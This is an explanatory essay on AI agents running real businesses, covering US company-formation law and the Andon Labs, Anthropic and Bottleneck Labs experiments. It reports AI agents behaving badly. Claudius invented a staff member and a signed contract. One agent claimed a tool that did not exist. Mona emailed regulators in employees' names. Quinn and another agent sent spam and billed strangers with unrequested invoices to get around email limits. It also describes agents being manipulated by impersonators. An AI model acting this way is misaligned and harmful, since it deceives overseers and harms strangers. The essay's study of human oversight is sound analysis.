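The company also needs a registered agent, a person or firm with an address in the state who accepts court papers for the company, so that anyone suing it knows where to deliver them. In Ohio, the registered agent must be a resident of the state or an organisation with a business address there, and must accept the appointment in writing. An AI agent could hire a commercial service for this, as most small companies do.

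Delaware, where many US companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be human, and Britain requires at least one human director. An LLC needs no directors. Its operating agreement, a private contract about how the company works, can set almost any procedure for making decisions, including one under which the company does whatever a particular program recommends. This is enough for a real-money test. The AI agent manages the company, while the organiser owns it as its member and can normally rewrite the agreement if things go wrong.

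Finally, the company needs a tax number, called an employer identification number (EIN), from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). To get one, it files Form SS-4, which must name a "responsible party". Unless the applicant is a government body, the responsible party must be a human with a taxpayer number who ultimately owns or controls the company. Form SS-4 may be the first document that reveals a human, because another company can sign the formation papers, serve as registered agent and be the sole member of an LLC. The person who signs the form declares under penalty of perjury that its contents are true.

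### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that LLC statutes already let software govern a company with no human in charge. A person forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns. The LLC then has no members, but it is still a legal person and still bound by the agreement.

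The method depends on how a state treats an LLC that has lost all its members. Under the uniform statute that many states base their own on, such a company dissolves after 90 days. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. For states where the agreement cannot override it, he suggested instead making two LLCs each other's only member before the human leaves, so that neither is ever without a member.

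Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejected this interpretation in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He argued that courts would not read statutes meant for businesses with owners as giving software legal personhood. The argument has some force, since judges consider a statute's purpose when its words produce a strange result. But LLC statutes deliberately leave much to the parties' agreement, so a judge would have to decide how far that freedom goes.

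Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed with Bayern and was alarmed. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that the method works for many kinds of company in many countries, and that criminals would benefit most from companies without human controllers. He doubted that governments could stop it, because a company can move to a more permissive jurisdiction and officials often don't know who controls the companies they register. Powell, who is less alarmed, accepts that such entities may be possible but notes that any state legislature can close the loophole by amending its LLC statute. Knobel would close it everywhere by requiring each company to have at least one verified human, which would also eliminate companies that own each other in a circle.

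Even if Bayern is right about company law, his LLC would be poorly suited to a real-money test. A US bank would still ask for an individual who controls the company, and the IRS would still ask for a responsible party. The founder could fill both roles before resigning, but the company must tell the IRS within 60 days when its responsible party changes, and it would then have nobody to name. The software would not own the company either. Bayern's LLC has no owner, and the program has only the control that the operating agreement gives it. Officials in Delaware have in mind an entity that an AI agent would manage from day to day, but its single member would be a person or organisation, according to Fortune (2026).

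### Manfred and Aineko LLC

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a startup project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company. JBizNews reports that ClawBank's post on X cited a registration for Aineko LLC in Ohio and said Manfred had acted without any direct instruction. According to Claw Times (2026), Manfred completed Form SS-4 on the IRS website, received an employer identification number (EIN) within seconds, opened an insured bank account and created a crypto wallet. Justice Conder, ClawBank's developer, told CoinDesk that to ClawBank's knowledge no AI agent had done this before.

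The evidence comes almost entirely from ClawBank, so Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* is right to report the company's formation as a claim. Other accounts contradict one another about human involvement. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells services to crypto developers, states that no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times writes that US law allows an AI agent to incorporate a company if a human co-signs the initial filing. The blog Rentier Digital says there was "no human in the financial loop", but a few lines later it says that "Conder filled a form".

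None of these accounts names the person who signed the articles, the registered agent or the responsible party. But Ohio required a person to sign the articles, and a resident or local organisation to accept appointment as registered agent. Conder's firm, Fraction Software, is in Kent, Ohio, so he or the firm could have done both, though ClawBank may have used a commercial service.

According to BlockEden.xyz, either ClawBank named Conder or another human as the responsible party when it applied for the company's tax number (EIN), in which case Manfred is not the company's controller on record, or the form contained statements the IRS would regard as inaccurate. The first is much more likely, because the IRS does not issue an EIN online without a human's taxpayer number. The speed of the process proves nothing about Manfred, since the IRS website issues EINs immediately to anyone whose application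 goes through.

The bank, too, would have had to identify a human who controls the company; only the wallet needed no human name. JBizNews reports that Manfred claimed to have a bank account in a manifesto published in April, before it registered the Ohio company. If that order is correct, the first account cannot have belonged to Aineko LLC, and some other person or company must have held it. But the registration may have come earlier than the announcement.

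ClawBank's claim that Manfred acted without direct instruction is hard to evaluate, but the agent's set-up steered it strongly towards forming a company. Conder gave it the persona of a fictional entrepreneur, and its manifesto includes a boast about having designed corporate constitutions. It ran on software that can form LLCs. An agent with that persona and those tools does not need much initiative to form a company. ClawBank announced in the same post that other agents on its system could now launch US companies, so the story was also an advertisement.

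Manfred most likely filled in and submitted a series of forms using at least one human's identity. This does save labour, and Meow sells a similar service. Claw Times makes a much stronger claim, that the LLC "belongs to the agent itself". But unless ClawBank has tried something like Bayern's method, which none of the accounts mentions, a person or another company is the member of Aineko LLC and owns whatever Manfred earns for it.

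### Who pays when an AI-run business breaks the law?

Suppose the umbrella shop's AI agent advertises flimsy umbrellas as windproof, sends ten thousand marketing emails with no way to unsubscribe, and pays the student who packs the orders less than the minimum wage. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects judges to decide who is responsible for an AI agent's acts by familiar means, namely agency law, product liability, contracts and statutes. In all three cases, the umbrella company would be the first to pay.

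The windproof claim breaks the federal ban on deceptive trade practices, which applies even without intent to deceive. The company could not defend itself by showing that the AI agent had invented the claim and nobody at the company knew. The emails break the CAN-SPAM Act, which covers both the sender and any business that has someone else send messages for it. The maximum penalty is over $50,000 per email, so the campaign could in theory cost more than $500 million. Actual penalties are far lower, but an AI agent can commit many violations quickly.

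The company may not be the only one liable for the student's wages. Federal wage law defines an employer to include "any person acting directly or indirectly in the interest of an employer". Courts have used this definition to hold individual managers liable, looking at who could hire and fire, who set the pay and who kept the records. In the umbrella shop, the AI agent does all of that, but it is not a person, so the student's lawyer would turn to the organiser, who could have overruled the agent. Whether that unused power is enough to make the organiser liable would depend on the facts, and there is little case law on AI managers.

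An LLC protects its members from the company's debts but not from liability for their own wrongdoing. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the consumer and spam rules, can pursue individuals who took part in a deception, or who had authority to control it and knew about it. Deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowing. Courts may also hold the owner liable for the company's debts if she gave it far too little money for its business or treated its funds as her own. Both mistakes are easy to make when a company is set up for a short experiment.

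The organiser might try to recover her losses from the firm that supplied the AI. She would have to show that the product was defective or that the supplier had broken its contract, and suppliers' standard terms usually put the risk on the customer. People who are not customers have had some success against suppliers. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant proceed with a claim against Workday, whose software screened candidates, on the theory that the corporation, not its software, had acted as the employers' agent.

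Knobel objects that punishment would deter nobody in a company without humans, since an AI agent cannot go to prison. In a real-money test, the threat of punishment still deters the organiser. If she opens the logs on the second day and finds that the agent has sent four thousand unlawful emails with six thousand to go, any lawyer would tell her to stop the campaign. Stopping it gives her a rescue role, and if she then tells the agent how to advertise instead, she takes on a decision role as well.

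## What did people do when AI agents ran physical shops?

Much of the public evidence on AI agents in physical retail comes from Andon Labs, a small startup with staff in San Francisco and Stockholm. It tests how AI models behave when they run an organisation for weeks or months. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, started with a simulated vending-machine business and then built a real one. Within about a year they had moved from an office fridge to a café and a boutique with a three-year lease. As the businesses grew, the agents gained more freedom to spend, and people took on heavier legal duties and far more physical work.

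### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout, and Anthropic's employees were the customers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius. The prompt, part of which appears in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, called Claudius the owner of a vending machine, gave it a starting balance and told it to make a profit. It also said Claudius would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero.

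Under the prompt's terms, Andon Labs would also restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee, but Claudius could "ask questions for free". The agent therefore had a financial reason to limit its use of labour but not advice. Its accounts would have looked the same whether it worked out prices alone or asked a human what to charge every day. Anthropic doesn't report the hourly rate or how many questions Claudius asked.

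Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, so its messages to suppliers went to Andon Labs, whose staff presumably bought the goods elsewhere in the company's name. The customers and the money were real, but no outside firm had to decide whether to accept an order from a program, and Claudius faced none of the paperwork that a new shopkeeper would.

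Within those limits, Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It lost money. It passed up $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that cost $15 online. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into giving them discount codes and free goods. One customer suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, and Claudius turned the idea into a service. Another questioned the employee discount because nearly every customer was an employee. Claudius announced that it would abolish the discount codes but was offering them again within days.

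Claudius took payments through Venmo, a payment app, but for a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. Anthropic doesn't name the real account's legal holder.

The other episode began on 31 March, when Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed that it had signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected, and it emailed Anthropic's security team. It then invented a meeting in which the team told it the whole thing was an April Fool's joke, and went back to work.

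Any agreement covering the restocking was presumably between Anthropic and Andon Labs, and everyone in the office knew that Claudius had not signed anything. An outside supplier who received the same message would have had little reason to doubt that a human shopkeeper had signed an agreement.

### Seven machines and a human at the checkout

By late August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Its *Safety Report* (2025) records six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. The report states that the agents "make all business decisions" and that Andon Labs staff may help with ordering and physical tasks, for a fee, when an agent asks. But it also says that no agent made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team".

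One of those interventions was built into every purchase, because a person had to complete the final step. Somebody copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each, but no human placed the order. If the agent had been able to buy the laptops itself, it would have gone bankrupt at once. In at least one case, staff also reviewed outgoing emails and stopped an agent from writing to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms for a customer who was pretending to have $1 million. These people had a decision role, but their vetoes do not appear in the accounts.

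Advice from Andon Labs saved the business after a "Happy Hour" in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 priced everything at $1. The agent accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck and let one customer buy $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. After a customer questioned the scheme's finances, the agent estimated its costs at about $493,000 against $40 of revenue and asked Andon Labs whether it should revise the orders. It cancelled them after this exchange. If Project Vend's terms still applied, Andon Labs did not charge for the advice.

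Andon Labs found that reminders of the profit goal from employees and friendly customers kept agents on track. Employees could tell when an agent needed a reminder because they read almost every customer conversation and used other AI models to scan the rest of the agents' output.

The agents also depended on staff to pay refunds by hand. One evening, when staff did not respond for about half an hour, the agent acting as chief executive filled its reasoning with capitalized text about a nuclear payment apocalypse. It could write notes about the refunds but could not issue them.

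An agent's account of who does what turned out to be poor evidence. One agent running on GPT-5 told Backlund that it had a script for filling an Amazon shopping cart, so a person only had to click the last button. The script didn't exist, but when questioned, the agent repeated the claim and gave the tool a name and a list of inputs. It finally asked a card holder to buy an Apple Watch for $299.

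### Project Vend grows up

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (18 December 2025) describes a better-run business in the second phase. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had customer-tracking software and a web browser, could see what each item had cost, and could use payment links to collect money before ordering. The organisers also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business had two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and loss-making weeks had largely disappeared.

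Anthropic added two more agents. Clothius, which designed merchandise, was a success. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, was supposed to impose discipline, and discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, so Cash was a poor substitute for a human check.

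Anthropic still deliberately withheld a payment interface from Claudius so that it would always consult a person before buying. The company doesn't report how often that person refused, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models and tools and how much came from the person declining bad orders.

Staff also stepped in when the agents' plans raised legal problems. An engineer proposed that the shop lock in a price for January's onions, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US statute bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to act as its security officer. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was below California's minimum. In another incident, employees convinced Claudius that a colleague named Mihir had been elected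 chief executive, and the project's overseers had to restore Cash to the position. Each intervention took only a few words, but the first two may have kept whoever was legally responsible for the shop from breaking the law.

Andon Labs kept the shelves stocked, and Anthropic thanks two people for doing the same in their own offices and another two for "some sales advice". Andon Labs also bought a laser-etching machine to put logos on tungsten cubes, which made it much easier for Clothius to sell some at a profit. Anthropic doesn't say whether the shop paid for the machine. If it didn't, the human proxy subsidized part of the profit on the cubes.

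Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", both to move goods and to get out of trouble with customers. It also lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where the customers were not the organisers' colleagues. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*.

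### Andon Market

In 2026 Andon Labs' founders, Petersson and Backlund, signed a three-year lease on a shop at Union and Webster streets in San Francisco's Cow Hollow. They gave an agent named Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, internet access and a corporate credit card. Luna was to open a store for less than $100,000 and turn a profit, although the founders did not expect one, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). When Andon Market opened on 1 April, Luna had failed to schedule anyone to work.

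The lease was the largest commitment in the experiment. Good Morning America put the rent at around $7,500 a month, which comes to $270,000 over three years, nearly three times Luna's budget. If Luna ran out of money in its first year, the tenant would still owe rent for the rest of the term. The founders had also chosen the location, one of the most important decisions in retail, before Luna made its first decision.

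Luna did make many decisions after that. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and selected the staff, as Stan reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). It found painters through the review site Yelp, then managed the shop by email, telephone and security camera. *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name from the thirteenth day, describes ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards, making consignment deals with artists and changing shifts, all without prior human approval. Luna also had access to the shop's bank account. When the checkout software broke, Luna turned to "the Board", presumably people at Andon Labs.

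If the post is accurate, Luna could spend money without a person completing each purchase, which the vending agents could not do. The post also insists that Luna owns the outcomes and that a failed store would be its own failure. That is fair in the sense that Luna chose the candles, but Luna cannot be legally responsible to the landlord.

Luna cannot employ anyone either. It advertised the jobs and picked the candidates, but Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone in the shop. Andon Labs guarantees their pay and gives them the usual legal protections, so it owes them their wages even if Luna fails to schedule them or spends the whole budget. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Andon Labs' launch post promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone, "for now". This is a sensible way to treat workers. It also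 reduced the risk that the experiment would lose staff if Luna managed them badly, since people who fear for their wages tend to leave.

The workers stock the shelves and look after customers, but they also exercise judgement. One of them, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). When Luna asks Carson to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the request because it would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster and told him to pick it up. Carson still calls it a decent manager and praises its flexibility about time off. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*, an employee describes his supervisor as "a damn near non-entity". Both men's accounts suggest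 that a physical job in a shop with an absent manager soon becomes a job of making decisions.

### Who fired the late employee?

In August, Andon Labs announced what it believed was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company's post, which refers to "Luna's decision to fire the employee". The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

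Stan's account makes that description seem generous. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave the worker warnings and extra training but took no action under the contract. Andon Labs eventually intervened and asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules, then assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

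As the legal employer, Andon Labs had to be involved in the review and the dismissal, but it did not have to prompt Luna to reconsider the worker. A manager asked to look up the attendance rules and then reconsider a worker who is nearly always late can guess what answer her employer expects. Before that request, Luna had issued warnings for months, which is the best evidence of how it manages staff when left alone. Lukas Petersson more or less conceded the point when he said a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

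Andon Labs has also said that its human managers intervene only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision, according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which cites Time magazine. Tolerating lateness is neither illegal nor unethical, so either the company applies its rule loosely or it doesn't count a pointed question as an intervention. The second possibility would matter more, because an organiser who doesn't count questions could use them to steer an agent all day and still report no interventions.

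### The shop's finances

In its early weeks, Andon Market spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to a reporter from the local news site SFGate quoted by Slashdot, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with the rent. Five months at $7,500 a month comes to $37,500, and early stock purchases bring the total to $52,500, before wages, decoration or computing. Yet the balance had fallen by only $40,000. Strong sales could explain the difference, but the reporter found no other customers in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon. Andon Labs more likely pays some of the bills, perhaps including the wages, from outside Luna's budget. In that case the balance understates the loss, and the company is subsidizing the shop in a way that the figures on the shop's screens don't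 show.

KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on 2 December 2026, includes a photograph of the checkout screen with $26,247.21 on a button. It is unclear whether this is the money left or total sales since April, but the shop is losing money either way. If it is the money left, the shop has used up another third of its original budget since September. If it is total sales, the shop has taken in about $3,300 a month, less than half its rent.

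The same screen lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the model behind Luna. People at Andon Labs have evidently replaced the original model during the run and kept the name Luna, so the shop's results to date come from more than one model.

### The café in Stockholm

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026, managed by an agent named Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs signed this lease too. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that once the company had the premises, it gave Mona the lease and some starting capital. Mona's instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them.

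Mona read the lease and listed its tasks, including registering the food business, getting the landlord's approval and paying a deposit of about $13,000 on time. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Mona then advertised for staff, read the applications, rejected candidates without enough experience of speciality coffee and hired two baristas. Mona also arranged electricity and internet contracts, opened accounts with wholesalers, and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, according to PBS's *The barista is human*.

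Mona seems to have done most of this administrative work. But European food law defines the operator of a food business as a natural or legal person, so the registration, like the contracts, must be in the name of Andon Labs or some other company or person. Mona also emailed city regulators in the names of two employees without their permission, and they might have had to answer for statements they never made.

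The baristas' physical work grew to include making up for Mona's mistakes. The agent missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and placed expensive emergency orders to compensate. One arrived at five in the morning and brought a barista in on his day off. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on the eggs and on the 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes that Mona bought for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf for customers to see. They also made commercial decisions to work around its mistakes, such as taking sandwiches off the menu on days when Mona ordered the bread too late.

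A woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby looks after the cash register and the technical side, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). She rarely comes in, since the aim is for Mona to manage without her. When the journalist visited, the telephone for talking to Mona didn't work, so an employee had to relay the questions.

The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Mona negotiated both deals, which made up over a quarter of the total if it includes them. The buyers may have been paying for the café's novelty as much as for coffee.

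By 12 May, sales had reached $5,700, and Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, blames needless supplies, including 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. The $13,000 deposit to the landlord is a likelier explanation. If Mona paid it from its budget, only about $3,000 went on everything else, and the landlord may eventually return the deposit. This would fit Andon Labs' explanation that the early figures reflected high set-up costs. It would also mean that the wages probably came from somewhere else, as at Andon Market.

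Sweden's labour authorities inspected the café, and it passed. Lichtenberg presents this as an achievement of AI agents. Mona's conduct as a manager presumably affected the result, though Mona managed imperfectly, often messaging the baristas outside working hours. But such an inspection examines whether the employer meets its duties, so the pass reflects well on whoever drew up the contracts and took responsibility for the workplace.

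### The claim of "no human input"

Lichtenberg describes the original vending machine as an attempt to let an agent run a business "entirely on its own, with no human input", and reports that Andon Labs' agents now run businesses with no human decision-makers. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide a mirage.

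Andon Labs' safety report contradicts the first description. In August 2025 people completed the agents' purchases, paid their refunds and helped one of them undo a ruinous sale. The company planned to keep a human in the loop for high-stakes actions until it was certain its systems could resist manipulation. Its slogan makes more sense as a goal, and the company has made some progress towards it. Luna has a credit card, and Mona negotiated with suppliers and applied for permits, whereas Claudius sent its orders to Andon Labs, which was posing as a wholesaler.

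The claim of "no human decision-makers" covers only decisions, and Lukas Petersson acknowledges that people still do the physical work. The claim may be close to true for everyday choices about stock, prices, suppliers and shifts. But people chose the premises, the budget and the model, and they decided when an employee's lateness was no longer acceptable. The SFGate reporter wrote that humans must rubber-stamp any decision Luna makes, which conflicts with Luna's statement that it places most orders without approval.

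A log that separated human decisions from Luna's could show who decided what. A commenter on the forum Hacker News asked for one, and Luna replied with a few examples from its week.

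## What did people do when AI agents ran online businesses?

Online businesses have no shelves to stock or counters to staff, so people had much less to do in the online tests of 2026 than in Andon Labs' shops. They opened accounts, supplied money and computers, and then mostly left the agents alone until an agent began to bother strangers. None of the agents made a profit. They repeatedly reached steps meant for a human, such as a bot check or a date-of-birth field, and handled them very differently from one another.

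### One agent, one app and a loss of $447

In July 2026 Bottleneck Labs, which experiments with AI-run businesses, gave an agent 24 hours to grow an existing business. The agent, Saul, ran on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, and the business was GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users. According to *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the company supplied a Mac mini with administrator rights, an email address, a Meow bank account holding $250, a virtual Visa card with another $100, and unlimited computing. The prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

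Saul did not have to complete a bank's identity check because someone had already done so to open the Meow account. Someone had also enrolled with Apple as the app's developer, which requires a legal name.

Bot detection was a bigger obstacle. Saul first checked the app's cash, users and subscriptions. It found parts of the app to improve but decided to look for customers instead. It could not post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, where developers announce new products, and login errors kept it out of Apple's and Meta's advertising systems. So it ordered 50 testers for $99.50 from TestFi, a service that supplies people to try out apps, to increase the user count. It set up the order to give the testers a reason to pay for the app, so Saul was paying people to become its customers.

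Saul took several attempts to pay the bill. It issued itself a virtual card through Meow but could not retrieve the security code, because that part of Meow's service did not work. The login for the Visa card had expired, and Saul logged back in with the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. It then traced the Meow account to an underlying account at Grasshopper Bank, but it had only Meow's access keys and no login for the bank. Eventually it emailed TestFi to ask how to pay by bank transfer. Bottleneck Labs admits that it had not tested the Meow card adequately. Human help with set-up usually makes an agent look more capable, but here poor set-up slowed Saul down, and a more capable model might have lost the same time.

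Some of the most useful help came from someone outside the experiment. Saul wanted to mention GutCheck on the website of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, so it emailed the group's founder, Jeffrey Roberts, who gave permission within a few hours. When a bot check stopped Saul from posting, it asked Roberts to post on its behalf, and he agreed. Roberts became a human proxy because he lent Saul his identity where the website admitted only humans. A count of the help given by the organiser's staff would leave him out.

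Saul also sent many promotional emails to people who had signed up to test the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, starting with a discounted $4.99 a year and ending at nothing. At one point the web browser used up the computer's memory, and Saul made no progress for three hours, until the machine restarted. Nobody at Bottleneck Labs seems to have stepped in, which suggests staff were leaving the agent alone.

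GutCheck ended the day with 66 users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447, but Saul's money fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50, which is exactly what the testers cost. The other $347.50 is most likely the cost of running the model, since Bottleneck Labs included running costs in the loss it reported for its next test. The model had read 320.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so the rate would be about a dollar per million. This explanation is uncertain because the rate in the later test, which used seven models, was roughly ten dollars per million.

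If it is right, the loss came out of two budgets. Saul chose to spend the $99.50, while Bottleneck Labs paid for the computing, which Saul could use without limit. A profit figure based on Saul's own accounts would have left out more than three-quarters of the cost.

### Seven agents and $12,431 in invoices

The company published a second test on 5 September, with seven models, three days and no existing product. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each agent had its own Mac mini, a Meow account with $300, an email address and a separate Stripe unit for taking payments. Bottleneck Labs also supplied browsing tools that could get past captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, which removed one of the obstacles that had stopped Saul. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

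There were seven bank accounts and seven Stripe units. Meow reuses a founder's identity check for later companies, so one person's selfie may have covered all seven bank accounts.

The agents attracted 11 genuine visitors and no customers. Bottleneck Labs reports revenue of $0, excluding $5 that the agent on Grok 4.5 paid itself. Counting that payment would have put the agent in the lead. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and the one on Meta's Muse slept for over 40 hours in a row. Saul, running on GPT 5.6 Sol, offered to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours and got no reply to its first 20 messages.

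Two agents did serious harm. G.R. Hawk, which ran on Grok 4.5, sold a résumé-rewriting service named ApplyBoost. It collected about 780 email addresses from Hacker News job threads and emailed their owners persistently. One recipient, who was getting about three ApplyBoost emails a day, started a public thread to ask whether anyone else was getting them.

Quinn, an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, built CodeProbe, a service that audits software projects on GitHub. It sent free reports to the projects' owners, hoping to sell them a paid audit. One developer recommended CodeProbe on X in exchange for a free audit, so the product had some value. When Quinn reached its email provider's limit, it bought a subscription to another provider and sent 113 more messages before that one blocked it too. It then noticed that Stripe emails invoices to customers, and issued 50 invoices to people who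 had ordered nothing. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599 and totaled $12,350. Quinn considered whether uninvited invoices were too aggressive, but concluded that they were "a legitimate sales action". Another agent, G.R. Hawk, also used Stripe invoices to get around its email limit, and billed strangers for $81.

Staff learned of Quinn's spam when the victims complained by email, then stopped Quinn's run and voided every invoice. They also stopped G.R. Hawk and disabled the agents' email addresses and the associated accounts.

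Quinn may have earned nothing partly because people intervened to protect the strangers. An invoice creates no debt if the recipient has ordered nothing, but some people pay bills without checking. If five recipients had paid the average of $247, Quinn would have made more than $1,200, easily the best score of the seven. The people who intervened also spared their company refunds and disputes, which would have reached its accounts only later.

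The human proxy who gave Quinn a verified identity on Stripe also unwittingly gave the agent some credibility. Stripe verifies the businesses that use it, so a recipient may well trust a Stripe invoice more than an email from a stranger. Legally, the invoices were the proxy's own.

The agents' combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, a loss of about $51 per agent. Computing cost about another $2,800, or about $400 per agent. As in July, most of the money lost never passed through an account that an agent controlled.

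### Fifteen businesses on Pion

In the third test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), the agents did sell things to strangers. AI agents think up their own businesses and compete for the highest profit. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, with $1,000 per business. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours. Andon Labs published the results on 5 December.

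The rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) barred human help. The agents also could not contact strangers uninvited, which ruled out the methods of Quinn and G.R. Hawk. They had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy, and sell something customers could not get by asking a chatbot.

The businesses ran on Pion, Andon Labs' platform for companies run by AI agents. Each started with a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could start other agents to work under it. Slashdot reported that Andon Labs announced in September that it was opening up the platform, so other organisers may soon run tests in the same way. "No human help" can only have applied after the test started, because some human must first have gone through the bank's checks on behalf of all fifteen businesses.

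| Model | Businesses with a sale | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 of 5 | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4 of 5 | 11 | $697.91 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 of 5 | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $256 |

Astra's total loss matches Saul's only by coincidence.

Claude made nearly all the sales. Four orders for the energy-code reports that builders need for permits brought in $316, and two orders for same-day funeral programmes brought in $338. The other five sales, four of them by a business named Santa Picked Up, came to about $44. The funeral business had the highest revenue of the fifteen businesses and the largest loss, $503, presumably because Claude advertised it heavily.

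Every sale in the test came through Google Ads. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by humans. At the human rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, still slightly less than the roughly $1,710 Claude spent. This lends some support to Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close to running a profitable business, but the test was small, with only five businesses per model over three days before Christmas.

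Astra won by spending very little. It put $65 per business into advertising and sold nothing. It also read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. Andon Labs said Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays a further comment that this conclusion owed more to pessimism than to data. Still, Astra was right about the scoring, because an agent that left its money untouched would have beaten all three models.

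The losses in the three tests are hard to compare because Andon Labs leaves out the cost of computing and Bottleneck Labs includes it. If we count only the money that left the agents' accounts, the businesses in MMM-Bench lost an average of $183 each, Saul lost $99.50 in July, and the September agents lost about $51 each. MMM-Bench, the test in which strangers bought something, had the largest losses, mainly because its agents had more money and were more willing to spend it on ads.

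Human help during the run is the least clear part of MMM-Bench. Astra filed 21 requests for human help, although the rules allowed none. Faisal reports that Neon completed tasks that the other models sent to a human, so Claude apparently asked for help too. He does not say what happened to the requests. If someone at Andon Labs carried them out, people took part in the businesses. If nobody did, Astra could not continue with those tasks while Neon could, and the rule put the more scrupulous model at a disadvantage.

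### People who open the accounts and step back

Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public site of Tally, an AI agent that had $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. The human who owns the business opened the accounts that an AI cannot lawfully open, gave Tally a prepaid card, and then left it to run the business alone.

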